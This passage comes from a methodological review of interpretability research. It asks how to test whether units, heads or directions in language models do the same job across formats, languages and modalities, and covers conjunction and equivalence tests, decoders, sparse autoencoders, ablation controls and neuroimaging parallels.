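| Division | 768 | 424 | 88.0% | 24.8% | 2.1% |

Most labelled neurons had some arithmetic role in every format, which is hard to explain if they respond to the layout of the prompt. The role often differed between formats, although many of the mismatches were partial. For multiplication, the label sets in two formats had an average Jaccard index of 0.76, compared with 0.57 for shuffled labels. Naganna and colleagues conclude that arithmetic in these models is largely independent of format. The evidence that the same neurons matter in each format is stronger than the evidence that they play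 the same role.

In all three formats, every prompt still ends with the model producing a number as a single token. For addition in symbols, nearly four fifths of the labels describe the result rather than the numbers being added. A neuron that makes the model more likely to output numbers ending in 7 could therefore rank highly in every format without taking part in the addition. A copying task such as "The door code is 57. To open the door, enter" would test for this, because it calls for a number but no calculation. Naganna and colleagues did not run such a control.

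When a model solved an arithmetic problem in one format but not in another, the researchers tried to repair the failure by copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The result is consistent with the neurons performing a shared calculation, but also with them only carrying the finished answer.

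Format can matter much more when the type of question changes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) examines function vectors, compact summaries of a task built from the attention heads with the largest effect on the answer. For the same concept, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal. The study also built "concept vectors" from heads whose activity was organised by concept across formats. These worked better than function vectors when the question type or language changed, but worse when the format stayed the same. Ranking heads by their effect in one format may therefore favour heads specific to that format.

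### New rules and new answer words

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave three models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. Normally the truth of the condition and the answer word go together, so a component that responds to one will appear to respond to the other. They separated the two by swapping the words in half of the rules:

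| | Number greater than 5 | Number 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule | cat | dog |

They then ran the model on one prompt but replaced one layer's activity at the last token with that layer's activity from another prompt. Suppose the first prompt has the standard rule and a large number, so the answer is "dog". The copied activity comes from a prompt with the swapped rule and a large number, where the answer is "cat". If the layer encodes whether the condition is true, the model will still answer "dog", because the condition is true in both prompts. If the layer encodes the answer word, the model will switch to "cat".

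In the middle layers of all three models, the answer depended on whether the condition was true. Copying from a prompt with a small number and the standard rule changed the answer in 96% to 100% of cases, while copying from a prompt with a large number and the swapped rule changed it in at most 2%. Thavarasa and Sukumar found that the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B also controlled the answer for other thresholds, membership of a set of numbers, and whether a letter was a vowel, which a mechanism specific to "greater than 5" could not explain.

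They also looked for a mechanism that turns the condition into an answer. In a later layer, they trained a small set of directions (weighted combinations of units) to swap "dog" and "cat". The directions swapped the two answers every time on new items. In Gemma 3 4B, they also worked without retraining when the rule was in Tamil (97% to 100% of cases) or Chinese (99%). But when the answer words were "fox" and "owl", the same directions changed the answer in no more than 1.3% of cases in any of the three models. A researcher who varied only the language might therefore have mistaken them for a general mechanism for choosing answers.

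This is because the translated prompts kept "dog" and "cat" in English. Thavarasa and Sukumar did this deliberately so that they could measure the answer the same way throughout, but it meant that changing the language did not change the answer words.

### Verb endings in 29 languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) did change the words, by testing verb agreement in 29 languages. Each prompt was a translation of "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", and the model had to produce the correct verb form. In 24 of the languages, the verb changes to match the subject, as in Spanish "hablo" and "hablas". It does not change in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish, and in English it changes only in the third-person singular ("he speaks").

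For each attention head in six models, the study replaced the head's output on a prompt with its output on the same prompt with a different subject, and measured how far the model shifted towards the other verb form. This gave each language a map with one score per head. Among the 24 languages with agreement, the maps had an average correlation of 0.59, ranging from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the subjects compared. A head tied to particular Spanish endings could not produce such a correlation across so many languages.

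The prompts still share a template. They all announce a conjugation and name the verb before giving the pronoun, so heads that respond to this textbook format could appear on every map. The four languages without agreement provide a check, because their prompts use the same template. On a broader measure that works for all the languages, their maps were much less similar to those of the other 24. In all six models, English maps resembled those of the 24 languages more closely when the test involved "he speaks" than when the verb stayed the same.

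Noise could also produce the same pattern. If changing the subject doesn't change the verb, replacing a head's output may have little effect, and the map will be mostly noise. A noisy map correlates weakly with every other map, and the correlations among the four languages without agreement were low. Gidi and colleagues could test this by making two Swedish maps from different prompts. If the two maps agree with each other but not with the Spanish map, Swedish depends on different heads. If the two Swedish maps don't agree, the low correlation with Spanish is uninformative.

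The correlations also use absolute scores, so a head that promotes the correct ending in one language and suppresses it in another counts as a match. A conjunction test that required matching signs would not count it.

### Text and images

Changing from text to images removes the written description entirely. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, built five tasks in both forms: counting, arithmetic, locating coloured objects, recalling facts and judging mood. In the counting task, the model receives either a list such as "car flower banana" or a picture of the objects, then answers how many bananas there are.

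They studied three models that accept both text and images. For each version of a task, they used attribution patching to find the smallest set of heads and neurons that preserved more than 80% of the model's performance. The text and image circuits for the same task shared only 18% of their components on average. They then exchanged parts of the two circuits to see whether each part could replace its counterpart:

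| Part of the prompt | Overlap (0 = random circuits, 1 = identical) | Result of exchanging that part |
|---|---|---|
| The picture or written description | About 0 | No better than random components |
| The question | 0.12 | Little loss |
| The position of the answer | 0.38 | Little loss |

The components at the question and answer positions were therefore largely interchangeable, even though most of them were different. The modality changed only partly, because the question was written text in both versions and the answer was always one word. A head that appears in both circuits at the question position might respond to the question's wording.

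Some components cannot pass a test across modalities. The model in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* has 32 layers for images, 32 for sound, and 36 language layers that receive the output of both. Written text goes straight to the language layers. A unit in the image layers receives nothing when the input is text, so it always fails a conjunction of text and images. Researchers should test only components that receive every kind of input in the conjunction.

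That study applied visual, auditory and cognitive localizers to one model, but it tested language, hard reasoning and theory of mind only with text. The people in the corresponding brain scans had listened to the false-belief stories. Also playing the stories to the model would allow a conjunction test across the written and spoken versions.

### General, or active on everything

A unit that passes in every format and language may still have a more general function than the one proposed. If the targets are always harder than the controls, for example, it may respond only to difficulty, as a brain region could in the naming experiments. The researcher therefore also needs control tasks in which a unit with the proposed function should show no effect.

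A useful control task contains the rival feature without the function. To separate theory of mind from difficulty, a researcher could contrast hard physics puzzles with easy ones. A unit that responds to difficulty should respond differently to the two, and one that responds only to beliefs should not. Two sets of random characters would be a poor control because neither unit would respond differently to them. A control is also uninformative if the input never reaches the component. In the multimodal model, the image layers showed no response to human voices, but the recordings had no video, so those layers had received no input.

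A nonsignificant result in a control task does not show that the effect is absent. Suppose a unit's true effect in that task is 0.2 standard deviations, the smallest effect the researcher cares about. With 100 texts of each kind, a two-sided test at the 5% level will miss it about 71% of the time. With fewer texts, the test will miss it more often, so the unit is more likely to appear specific.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as some margin δ in one direction or the other. With d for the observed effect in standard deviations and n texts of each kind, the researcher rejects this hypothesis at the 5% level if both

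(d + δ) / √(2/n) > 1.64 and (δ − d) / √(2/n) > 1.64

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the effect to lie entirely between −δ and δ. Here are four possible results in a control task, with δ = 0.2:

| Observed effect | Texts of each kind | Two-sided p-value for "no effect" | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100 | 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.38 | Undecided |
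| 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.65 | −0.05 to 0.09 | Negligible |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.17 | Real but negligible |
| 0.30 | 1,000 | Below 0.0001 | 0.23 to 0.37 | The unit responds |

With fewer than 136 texts of each kind, the interval is too wide for any result to count as negligible. If the true effect is zero, about 430 texts of each kind give an 80% chance of showing that it is negligible. With a correction for 131,072 units, the same chance requires about 1,940. As in the strict conjunction test, the researcher does not need to correct for the number of tasks if every test must succeed, including those for a response in a target task and those for a negligible effect in a control.

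Researchers often skip this step. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* compares how well its model and two baselines predict brain activity, and treats the lack of a significant difference in 11 of 12 brain regions as a match. That conclusion is probably right, but the evidence for it is the small size of the differences, not their lack of significance. Even the one significant difference was only about 0.005 in a correlation of 0.6.

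Thavarasa and Sukumar came closer to an equivalence test by setting an advance limit of 20% on how often copying from the swapped rule, with the condition still true, could change the answer. The observed rates were 2% or lower, with more than 200 items for each model and language, so even the upper confidence limits would be around 5%.

### How far apart the tasks should be

Thavarasa and Sukumar also trained one set of directions on two word pairs together, "dog/cat" and "block/allow". The directions swapped both pairs perfectly, but they swapped "fox/owl" in at most 1% of cases. They worked up to 46% of the time with "flag/approve", which is close in meaning to "block/allow". A researcher who had tested only "flag/approve" would have thought the mechanism partly general, so success on a new task that closely resembles an old one is weak evidence of generality.

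How much the tasks need to differ depends on the claim. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, 20 of the 24 languages with agreement are Indo-European, and the others are Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish. That is a good range for a claim about European languages, but a claim about verb agreement in general would need more languages from other families.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, raises the same issue for models. Researchers study a few models and draw conclusions about a larger population, often without defining it. He began with what should be an easy case, comparing copies of the same model trained from different random starting values. Heads that attend to the previous token emerged at similar stages of training in each copy, though their positions in the network varied more.

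The same order makes sense for tasks. A researcher can reword the stories first, then change the answer format, and change the language or modality last. If a unit's effect disappears after the first rewording, there is little reason to build the tasks that take more work.

Tasks can also be too different. Detecting a lie in a written story may depend on tracking who knows what, while detecting one in a recording may depend on hearing hesitation in the speaker's voice. A unit that tracks knowledge would then fail the test on the second task because that task doesn't require its function. Making the tasks more different removes possible confounds but makes it less certain that they require the same function.

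### What a failed conjunction means

Suppose a unit has an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations in four tasks and no significant effect in the fifth. If the 90% interval in the fifth task runs from −0.05 to 0.35, the effect could be as large as in the other four, and the researcher needs more texts. If the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.08, the effect is negligible and more texts won't help.

Low power may explain why the combined localizer in *On Emergent Social World Models* selected so few units. If its 24 comparisons were independent and each had 80% power, a truly general unit would pass all of them only 0.5% of the time. The comparisons share stories, so the real figure would be higher, but many general units could still have failed.

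A negligible effect may also mean that the model can't do the task. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models in the arithmetic study, solved 73% of multiplication problems written as code but only 21% of those written as symbols. A neuron that helps with multiplication might have little effect on problems that the model mostly gets wrong. For this reason, Naganna and colleagues kept only correctly solved problems, and Thavarasa and Sukumar required at least 85% accuracy. Under these rules, the results apply only to problems the model can solve, and those may be easier in one format than in another.

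The researcher may also have measured in the wrong place. Thavarasa and Sukumar's criterion failed in one of 18 combinations of model and language, Qwen3 8B in Tamil, where one kind of copying changed the answer in 57% of cases instead of the required 60%. Their rule had chosen a layer slightly too late in the network, and Tamil passed at the layer where the condition had its strongest effect. The researcher can also check whether any other component distinguishes the targets from the controls. If none does, the task is suspect, but if many do, the task works and the problem is probably with the unit.

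Even a convincing failure is evidence only about the unit tested. To conclude that no unit in the network is general, a researcher would have to show that every unit has a negligible effect in at least one task. Even then, the model could use the same procedure across tasks but carry it out with different components, as Nikankin and colleagues found when they exchanged parts of the text and image circuits.

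A function may also be spread over so many units that none has a large effect alone. In one test on Gemma 3 4B, Thavarasa and Sukumar copied activity along a single trained direction in a middle layer. This moved the model 67% of the way towards the other answer, compared with 3% for a random direction. If many units each contribute a little to such a direction, a conjunction test on single units could miss it.

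## Whether a shared unit does the same job in each task

When a unit passes a conjunction test, researchers usually want to conclude that the tasks share a mechanism. The argument goes like this:

1. The unit is more active on the targets than on the controls in both task A and task B.
2. A unit has only one function.
3. So the same function is at work in both tasks.

A conjunction test supports only the claim that a unit responds in each task. Concluding that the unit does the same job in each task requires an assumption about how networks are organised, and that assumption is often false in language models. It looks safer for a unit than for a brain area, because a unit has no smaller parts that could each do a different job.

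### How one neuron comes to have several functions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". If every feature needed its own neuron, a layer of 4,096 neurons could represent at most 4,096 features. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a direction across many neurons and letting these directions overlap.

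For example, two neurons can store three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Z | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each neuron's activity by the number in that feature's row and adding the results. If only X is present, the readings are 1 for X and −0.5 for Y and Z. The later layer gets the right answer by ignoring negative readings, and this also works when only Y or only Z is present. If all three features are present, the activity cancels to zero and the information is lost, so superposition works best for features that rarely occur together.

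Neuron 1 helps to represent all three features, so it makes little sense to look for its single function. Larger layers have room for many more features. Two random directions in a layer of 4,096 neurons typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical), so reading one feature picks up very little of another.

### A neuron that passes for two different reasons

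Suppose both neurons in another network average 0 on the control texts, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Their averages on the targets are:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 2 | 2 |
| Task B | 2 | −2 |

With 100 texts of each kind, neuron 1 has an expected t of about 14 in both tasks, so it passes any reasonable conjunction test. But the network reads the answer to task A from the sum of the two neurons, and the answer to task B from neuron 1 minus neuron 2. These two directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

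A decoder, a simple classifier that predicts the condition from the activity, would reveal the difference. Trained on task A, it learns to add the two neurons' activity and classifies 92% of new texts from task A correctly. On task B it scores 50%, because the sum averages zero for both targets and controls. Ablating neuron 1 would harm performance on both tasks, so it wouldn't reveal that they use different directions.

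### A shared direction that no unit reveals

A conjunction test on single units can also miss a direction that two tasks share. Suppose tasks A and B use exactly the same direction, spread evenly over 4,096 units, and targets and controls differ by 3 standard deviations along it. Each unit then differs by only 3/64 ≈ 0.047 standard deviations. With 100 texts of each kind, the expected t for a single unit is 0.33, so almost certainly no unit passes after correction for multiple comparisons. Reaching t = 5 in a typical unit would take about 22,800 texts of each kind.

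Anyone who knew the direction could classify 93% of texts correctly in either task, but a decoder has to estimate it from noisy data. If a decoder trained on task A uses the difference between the average activity on targets and controls, it would classify about 68% of new texts from that task correctly after training on 100 texts of each kind, and 86% after 1,000. It would be just as accurate on task B.

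### Physical pain and social rejection

Brain-imaging researchers faced the same problem when two tasks activated the same voxels. Peelen and Downing (2007), in *Using multi-voxel pattern analysis of fMRI data to interpret overlapping functional activations*, addressed it by looking at patterns across voxels. *Patterns of fMRI activity dissociate overlapping functional brain areas* (2006) had introduced a simple version of this method. Within a region, the researcher correlates the voxels' t-values for one contrast with their t-values for the other. If the same neurons produce both responses, voxels that respond strongly in one contrast should respond strongly in the other.

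That study looked at areas that respond to biological motion, the movement of people and animals. They overlapped with areas selective for bodies, faces and motion in general, but voxel by voxel, only selectivity for bodies was correlated with selectivity for biological motion. *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind* applied the method to the false-belief contrast and an attention task. In two regions of the temporo-parietal junction, the t-values for one contrast explained only 3% and 1% of the variance in the other.

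In the best-known case, *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain* (2011) reported that looking at a photograph of an ex-partner activated areas involved in the sensory side of physical pain. In *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection* (2014), Woo, Koban and colleagues reanalysed scans of 40 people from that work together with 20 more. All had recently been through an unwanted break-up. In some trials they looked at a photograph of the ex-partner or a friend, and in others they felt painful heat or harmless warmth on the forearm. The heat and the ex-partner's photograph increased their distress ratings by similar amounts.

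Woo and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise pain and another to recognise rejection, then tested each on people whose scans it had not seen:

| Classifier | Heat or warmth | Ex-partner or friend |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | 92% | 59% |
| Rejection | 59% | 80% |

Neither of the two 59% accuracies differs significantly from chance (50%). The two classifiers' voxel weights were also uncorrelated (r = −0.04).

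The classifiers failed to transfer partly because of how Woo and colleagues trained them. The pain classifier learned to separate heat from all the other conditions, including the ex-partner photographs. If heat and the photographs both raised the same signal, the classifier would learn to give that signal less weight. This design suits the goal of finding patterns specific to each experience, but it makes the table weak evidence that nothing is shared. The 95% intervals for the two 59% results also run from 47% to 72%, so some transfer remains possible.

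Their other analyses are more convincing. In six regions that both experiences activated, including the dorsal anterior cingulate and the anterior insula, they compared the pattern for heat minus warmth with the pattern for ex-partner minus friend. No region showed a significant correlation. They also searched the whole brain with small local classifiers, each trained only against its own control condition. Classifiers did transfer between pain and rejection in some places, such as the right temporo-parietal junction and the striatum, but not in the main pain-processing regions. (They then chose the part of the cingulate where transfer had failed and reported that classifiers there scored about 50% across tasks, which is circular.)

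Woo and colleagues now reject their earlier reading of the overlap. They attribute the change to the finer analysis, not to the 20 extra people. They also note that although different patterns imply that different populations of neurons are active, similar patterns could still come from different neurons, because a scanner blurs the activity of many neurons together.

Pattern analysis doesn't always distinguish the tasks. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* found patterns that were common to two ways of making people feel another person's pain but did not respond to other unpleasant, arousing pictures.

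A weaker version of the method tests only whether a classifier can tell two tasks apart. *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking* found that thinking about oneself and thinking about another person activated many of the same areas but produced distinguishable patterns. This result is compatible with a shared mechanism, because two tasks can share one direction and differ in others. Distinguishable patterns are also easy to find. *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* could decode the mental process, the format or the modality of a task almost everywhere in the cortex. A classifier's failure to transfer from one task to the other is better evidence that the tasks use different representations.

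### Heads that two tasks share in GPT-2

In an early study of this question in language models, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared what shared components of GPT-2 Medium do in two tasks. In the first, the prompt says that Matthew and Robert were at school and ends with "Robert gave a ring to". The correct answer is "Matthew". In the second, the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one.

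Each circuit was traced by path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt but lets the change reach only selected later parts of the model. Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word ("Robert", or the object in the question) and end with "mover heads", which copy a word they attend to into the answer. The middle step differs. In the names task, inhibition heads reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated name, while in the colours task other heads pass them information about the object in the question.

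Of the 32 heads that were important in at least one task, 25 were important in both. The inhibition heads were not among the 25, although they were also active in the colours task, where they attended to the colour words. Replacing their activity improved the model's preference for the correct colour by 1% to 3%. A conjunction test on activity could therefore accept heads that help in only one of the tasks.

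Merullo and colleagues then forced three inhibition heads and one other head to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong, and the fourth head directly lowers the probability of any word it attends to. The change in the mover heads is better evidence that the inhibition heads could do the same job in the colours task when they received a useful signal. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names task.

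Two tasks can also share a procedure without sharing their most important heads. In the larger GPT-2 XL, the ten most important heads for the names task did not overlap with the ten most important for the colours task. Yet five of the top ten for the names task behaved the same way in the colours task, four of them as mover heads.

### The same facts with a different question

The names and colours tasks use different words, so a head might behave differently because of the text rather than the task. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, removed this difference by changing only the question in each prompt. The prompt states whether each of three arrows, A→B, B→C and A→C, is present or absent. One question is whether A→B and B→C are both present, and another is whether A→C is present.

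One study chose three attention heads and one later site in five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It pushed each head's output slightly in both directions and measured the response later in the model. In the smallest model, pushing the first head by one standard deviation moved the third head by only 0.011 standard deviations under one question and about twice that, 0.024, under the other.

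They also report that this pattern of influence changed more between questions than the pattern of importance, which they measured by how much worse the answer got when they replaced each site's activity with its average. That comparison is hard to interpret because the later site accounted for at least 97.8% of the squared size of the importance pattern, so changes in the heads could barely alter it. With only the three heads included, influence changed more than importance in two of the four models compared and less in the other two.

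In a second, clearer experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett asked each model either "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" or the same question about Fact 2. They computed the average difference in early activity between the two questions and added it while the model read a question about Fact 1. In both models tested, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, this kind of edit switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers, and left it correct on all 512 prompts where they required the same answer. Random edits changed none of the answers.

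The same heads then carried different information. A fact's share is how much a head's output changed when that fact changed, as a percentage of the total for all three facts. Fact 2's share rose by 97 percentage points in one late head in Gemma and by 92 points in one late head in Qwen.

Whether that head does the same job for both questions depends on how the researcher describes the job. The head changed jobs if its job is to represent Fact 1, but not if its job is to carry whichever fact the question asks about. A conjunction test can't determine which description is right, and its result depends on which prompts the researcher compares. The head should pass for both questions when the comparison is between prompts whose answer is true and prompts whose answer is false, but it should respond strongly for only one question when the comparison is between prompts with and without Fact 1.

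A change in what a head responds to is also weak evidence of how much the head matters. Restoring any single selected head to its original output undid at most 1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer. Most late heads switched to the new fact, as one would expect near the end of a network once an earlier layer has selected the fact to report.

In the last experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett asked versions of the two models, fine-tuned on these tasks, whether two arrows were both present. The first arrow can affect the answer only if the second is present. They added the same change to an earlier head with and without the second arrow. The average squared response of a later head was 1.4 times as large in Gemma, and 1.5 times as large in Qwen, when the second arrow was present. So the effect of a given output on the rest of the network can depend on the context, which a test of the earlier head's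 activity alone would miss.

### Separating tasks by rotating the activity

In the two-neuron example, adding and subtracting the neurons' activities gives two new coordinates, one for each task. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such coordinates in real networks. They multiplied a layer's activity by a matrix and divided the result into three blocks, one for each of two functions and one for everything else. They compared three kinds of matrix. The strictest only reorders the units, so each unit belongs to one block. The next allows rotations, and the loosest allows almost any invertible linear transformation.

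The first test used small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, including responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. The score measured how selectively removing one block at a time harmed the matching task. In networks with the softplus activation function, assigning units to tasks scored 0.59 and a rotation scored 0.73. In networks with the tanh activation function, assigning units scored 0.00, a rotation 0.37 and a general linear transformation 0.47. Most units in the tanh networks varied by similar amounts in both tasks, so they would have looked like shared units, yet removing the right combination of units mainly harmed one task.

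The evidence for language models is less direct. Saha and colleagues trained the transformations so that one block would represent a sentence's grammar and the other its meaning. They then checked whether the nearest neighbours of a sentence in each block had the same structure or the same meaning. These scores give the matching block's relative advantage over the other block:

| Kind of transformation | Grammar | Meaning |
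|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| General linear | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The abstract describes this as a separation under ablation, but the main language-model experiment measures retrieval and doesn't remove anything. The table shows that grammar and meaning are much easier to separate by direction than by unit, but not that the model uses the two blocks independently. Saha and colleagues say that testing behaviour is the natural next step.

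### What to add to a conjunction test

A decoder is the easiest test to add to a conjunction. The researcher trains it to separate targets from controls in task A, then tests it on new texts from task A and on task B. The new texts from task A are needed because a decoder that fails on them can't be expected to transfer. The researcher should repeat the test with the tasks swapped. The decoder should use all the units in a layer, since keeping only those that passed the conjunction would discard most of a direction spread across many units. A decoder can also transfer because both tasks share a confound.

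Comparing directions gives a measure of similarity instead of a pass or fail. The direction for each task is the list of differences between the units' average activity on targets and on controls. Noise lowers the cosine between two such directions, so the researcher should split each task's texts in half and calculate

corrected cosine = cosine between tasks / √(cosine within A × cosine within B)

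where each cosine compares two halves. If the cosine between tasks is 0.3, and the halves of A and B have cosines of 0.4 and 0.5 with each other, the corrected value is 0.3/√0.2 ≈ 0.67. The directions are much more alike than 0.3 suggests. Tasks that share control texts would have an inflated cosine, so each half needs its own controls.

Comparing the decoders' weights is less reliable. If one unit carries a signal plus noise and another carries only the same noise, a good decoder subtracts the second from the first, so the second unit gets a large weight although it carries no signal. *Adaptive coding in the human brain* corrected for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data before checking whether the same voxels contributed to two tasks.

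Neither method shows that the network uses the information. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* makes the same objection to decoding from brain scans. In a network, researchers can test this by swapping activity between tasks. They run the model on a target from task A, copy the relevant activity into a run on a control from task B, and check whether the model now treats the control as a target. Copying activity from another target in task B shows the largest effect to expect, and making a random change of the same size gives a baseline.

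Copying the activity of only one unit between tasks can make separate mechanisms look shared, which is the mistake the swap was meant to catch. In the two-neuron example, copying only neuron 1 from a task A target into a task B control moves the task B reading from 0 to 2, halfway to its target value of 4. This looks like partial evidence of a shared mechanism. Copying both neurons leaves the reading at 2 − 2 = 0, which is correct because the tasks use perpendicular directions.

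The tasks should also have different answers. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on symbolic prompts also had effects on prompts in ordinary language. The answer in both tasks was "yes" or "no", and the paper acknowledges that the heads might only process the answer in both tasks, not weigh the evidence in both.

### Sparse-autoencoder features as components

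If single units mix several functions, a researcher could run the conjunction test on something else. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a large set of learned directions, using only a few at a time:

activity ≈ constant + f₁ × direction 1 + f₂ × direction 2 + …

Most of the f values are zero for any given text. Each direction and its f value together make up one of the autoencoder's features. The researcher can test the f values as if they were units.

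This would solve both problems in the worked examples if the autoencoder learned the right directions. In the two-neuron network, one feature would respond in task A and another in task B, so neither would pass the conjunction test. In the network with 4,096 units, a single feature would capture the whole difference of 3 standard deviations and would pass with t ≈ 21 in each task.

An autoencoder's features may not match the network's functions, because its training rewards only accurate rebuilding with few features. A large autoencoder may replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, such as one for false beliefs about places and another for false beliefs about people. Each narrow feature would then fail a conjunction test of the two tasks, even if the model handles both in the same way. Researchers could test groups of features with similar directions, provided they form the groups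 on texts separate from those used in the test. The shared direction might also be in the part of the activity that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. To check, researchers can put the rebuilt activity back into the model and see whether it still performs both tasks.

The values of a feature that is zero on most texts don't follow a bell curve, so a permutation test is safer than a t-test when there are few texts. There may also be far more features than units, which requires a stricter correction for multiple comparisons.

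Sparse-autoencoder features are probably better candidates than single units for a representation that several tasks share. But they don't remove confounds or show what the rest of the network does with the feature. Mohapatra and Bassett suggest comparing features across tasks to see whether a shared head uses different features in each task, or whether the same features have different effects later in the network. A conjunction test on features could help with the first possibility, but testing the second requires an intervention such as swapping activity.

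## Whether removing the shared units harms every task

A unit can respond in every task, and even carry the same information in each, without being necessary for any of them. Later layers may not use its output, or other units may carry the same information. To find out whether a model depends on a set of shared units, a researcher has to ablate them and measure how much performance falls on each task.

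### A causal conjunction

A causal conjunction is the claim that ablating the units lowers performance in every task by more than a matched ablation does, and that it spares control tasks. A matched ablation removes the same number of units of the same kind, chosen without regard to the tasks. For task k,

extra loss in task k = accuracy after the matched ablation − accuracy after ablating the shared units

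The conjunction null is that the extra loss is zero or negative in at least one task. To reject it, the researcher needs a significant extra loss in every task, and a significant average across tasks is not enough. Suppose a model answers 500 questions in each of four tasks and scores 80% in all of them after the matched ablation. The extra losses from removing the shared units are 24, 1, 0 and −1 percentage points. The average loss is 6 points with a standard error of about 1.3, which is highly significant, even though only one task depends on the units.

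A single random set may happen to be unusually harmful or harmless, so the researcher should draw several. With R random sets, the p-value for a task is

p = (1 + number of random sets that cause at least as large a loss) / (R + 1)

As with randomised networks, 20 sets are enough to reach p < 0.05, and the same sets can serve for every task.

The control tasks need an equivalence test. If the ablation changes whether the model is right on 10% of a control task's questions, with as many gains as losses, the test needs about 950 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the true loss is under 3 points.

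Removing the shared units can harm every task even if no single unit matters in all of them. If 50 of 100 units matter only for task A and the other 50 only for task B, removing all 100 will harm both. Choosing the units with a conjunction test on their activity makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a unit may respond in both tasks but affect the answer in only one. So researchers also need to estimate each unit's effect on each task.

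### Damage that is too general

Some units matter for almost anything a model does. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) notes that a few units can have activity up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that storing their values less precisely can ruin a model. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the language units found by AlKhamissi and colleagues include such outliers. If so, the loss of grammar after removing those units might be part of a general loss of ability. Welch's t gives some protection, but an outlier's activity could still differ reliably between sentences and non-words. Only control tasks can show whether removing it harms more than language.

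A random set is a weak comparison for this reason. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani matched their random sets to each task's circuit in size and in the mix of attention heads and MLP blocks (the part of each layer that contains the neurons). For most of their six tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing the random set. But removing a task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more harm on average than removing the circuits of the other five tasks with one method of finding circuits, and 5.4 points more with another. So most of the harm had little to do with the particular task. When they worked with single neurons instead, removing a task's own circuit did far more harm than removing another task's.

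The same doubt applies to *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026). It studied two models that accept images and text, using four tasks with the same images but different instructions. Among the important neurons, those shared by several tasks mattered more than those specific to one task. This could be because the tasks share a mechanism, or because the shared neurons matter for producing any output.

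### Damage that other components repair

Ablation can also understate what a unit does. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer caused another to increase its effect, partly compensating for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect compensation after ablating single attention heads, across model sizes and families.

Suppose a model prefers the right answer by 4 points of log-odds, and one head contributes 3 of them. If a backup head supplies 2 points after the first head is ablated, the preference falls only to 4 − 3 + 2 = 3. The model still answers correctly, so its accuracy doesn't change, even though the removed head had supplied most of the preference. If the backup operates in only one of two tasks, the removed head will fail the causal conjunction even though the intact model uses it in both.

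Measuring the preference as well as the accuracy helps, as does removing suspected backups together with the units. Compensation is another reason to draw only tentative conclusions from the small extra losses in *On Emergent Social World Models* and from the failure to simulate aphasia by removing shared heads.

### What to put in place of the removed activity

The result also depends on what replaces the unit's activity. The unit may rarely take the value zero, so setting it to zero may do part of its damage by giving later layers abnormal input. Using the unit's average activity is milder but can cause the same problem. Activity from another prompt is a value the unit really takes, but if that prompt has a different answer, the replacement also pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

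Say a unit's activity is +1 when the right verb is "are" and −1 when it is "is", and it adds that amount to the model's preference for "are". The rest of the model adds another 0.5. On a prompt that needs "are", the possible results are:

| Replacement | Preference for "are" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | Right |
| Average (0) | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | Right |
| Activity from an "is" prompt | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | Wrong |

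The last row shows that the unit carries information that affects the answer, but not that the model needs the unit, because the model would still be right without the misleading value.

### Theory-of-mind and mathematics units

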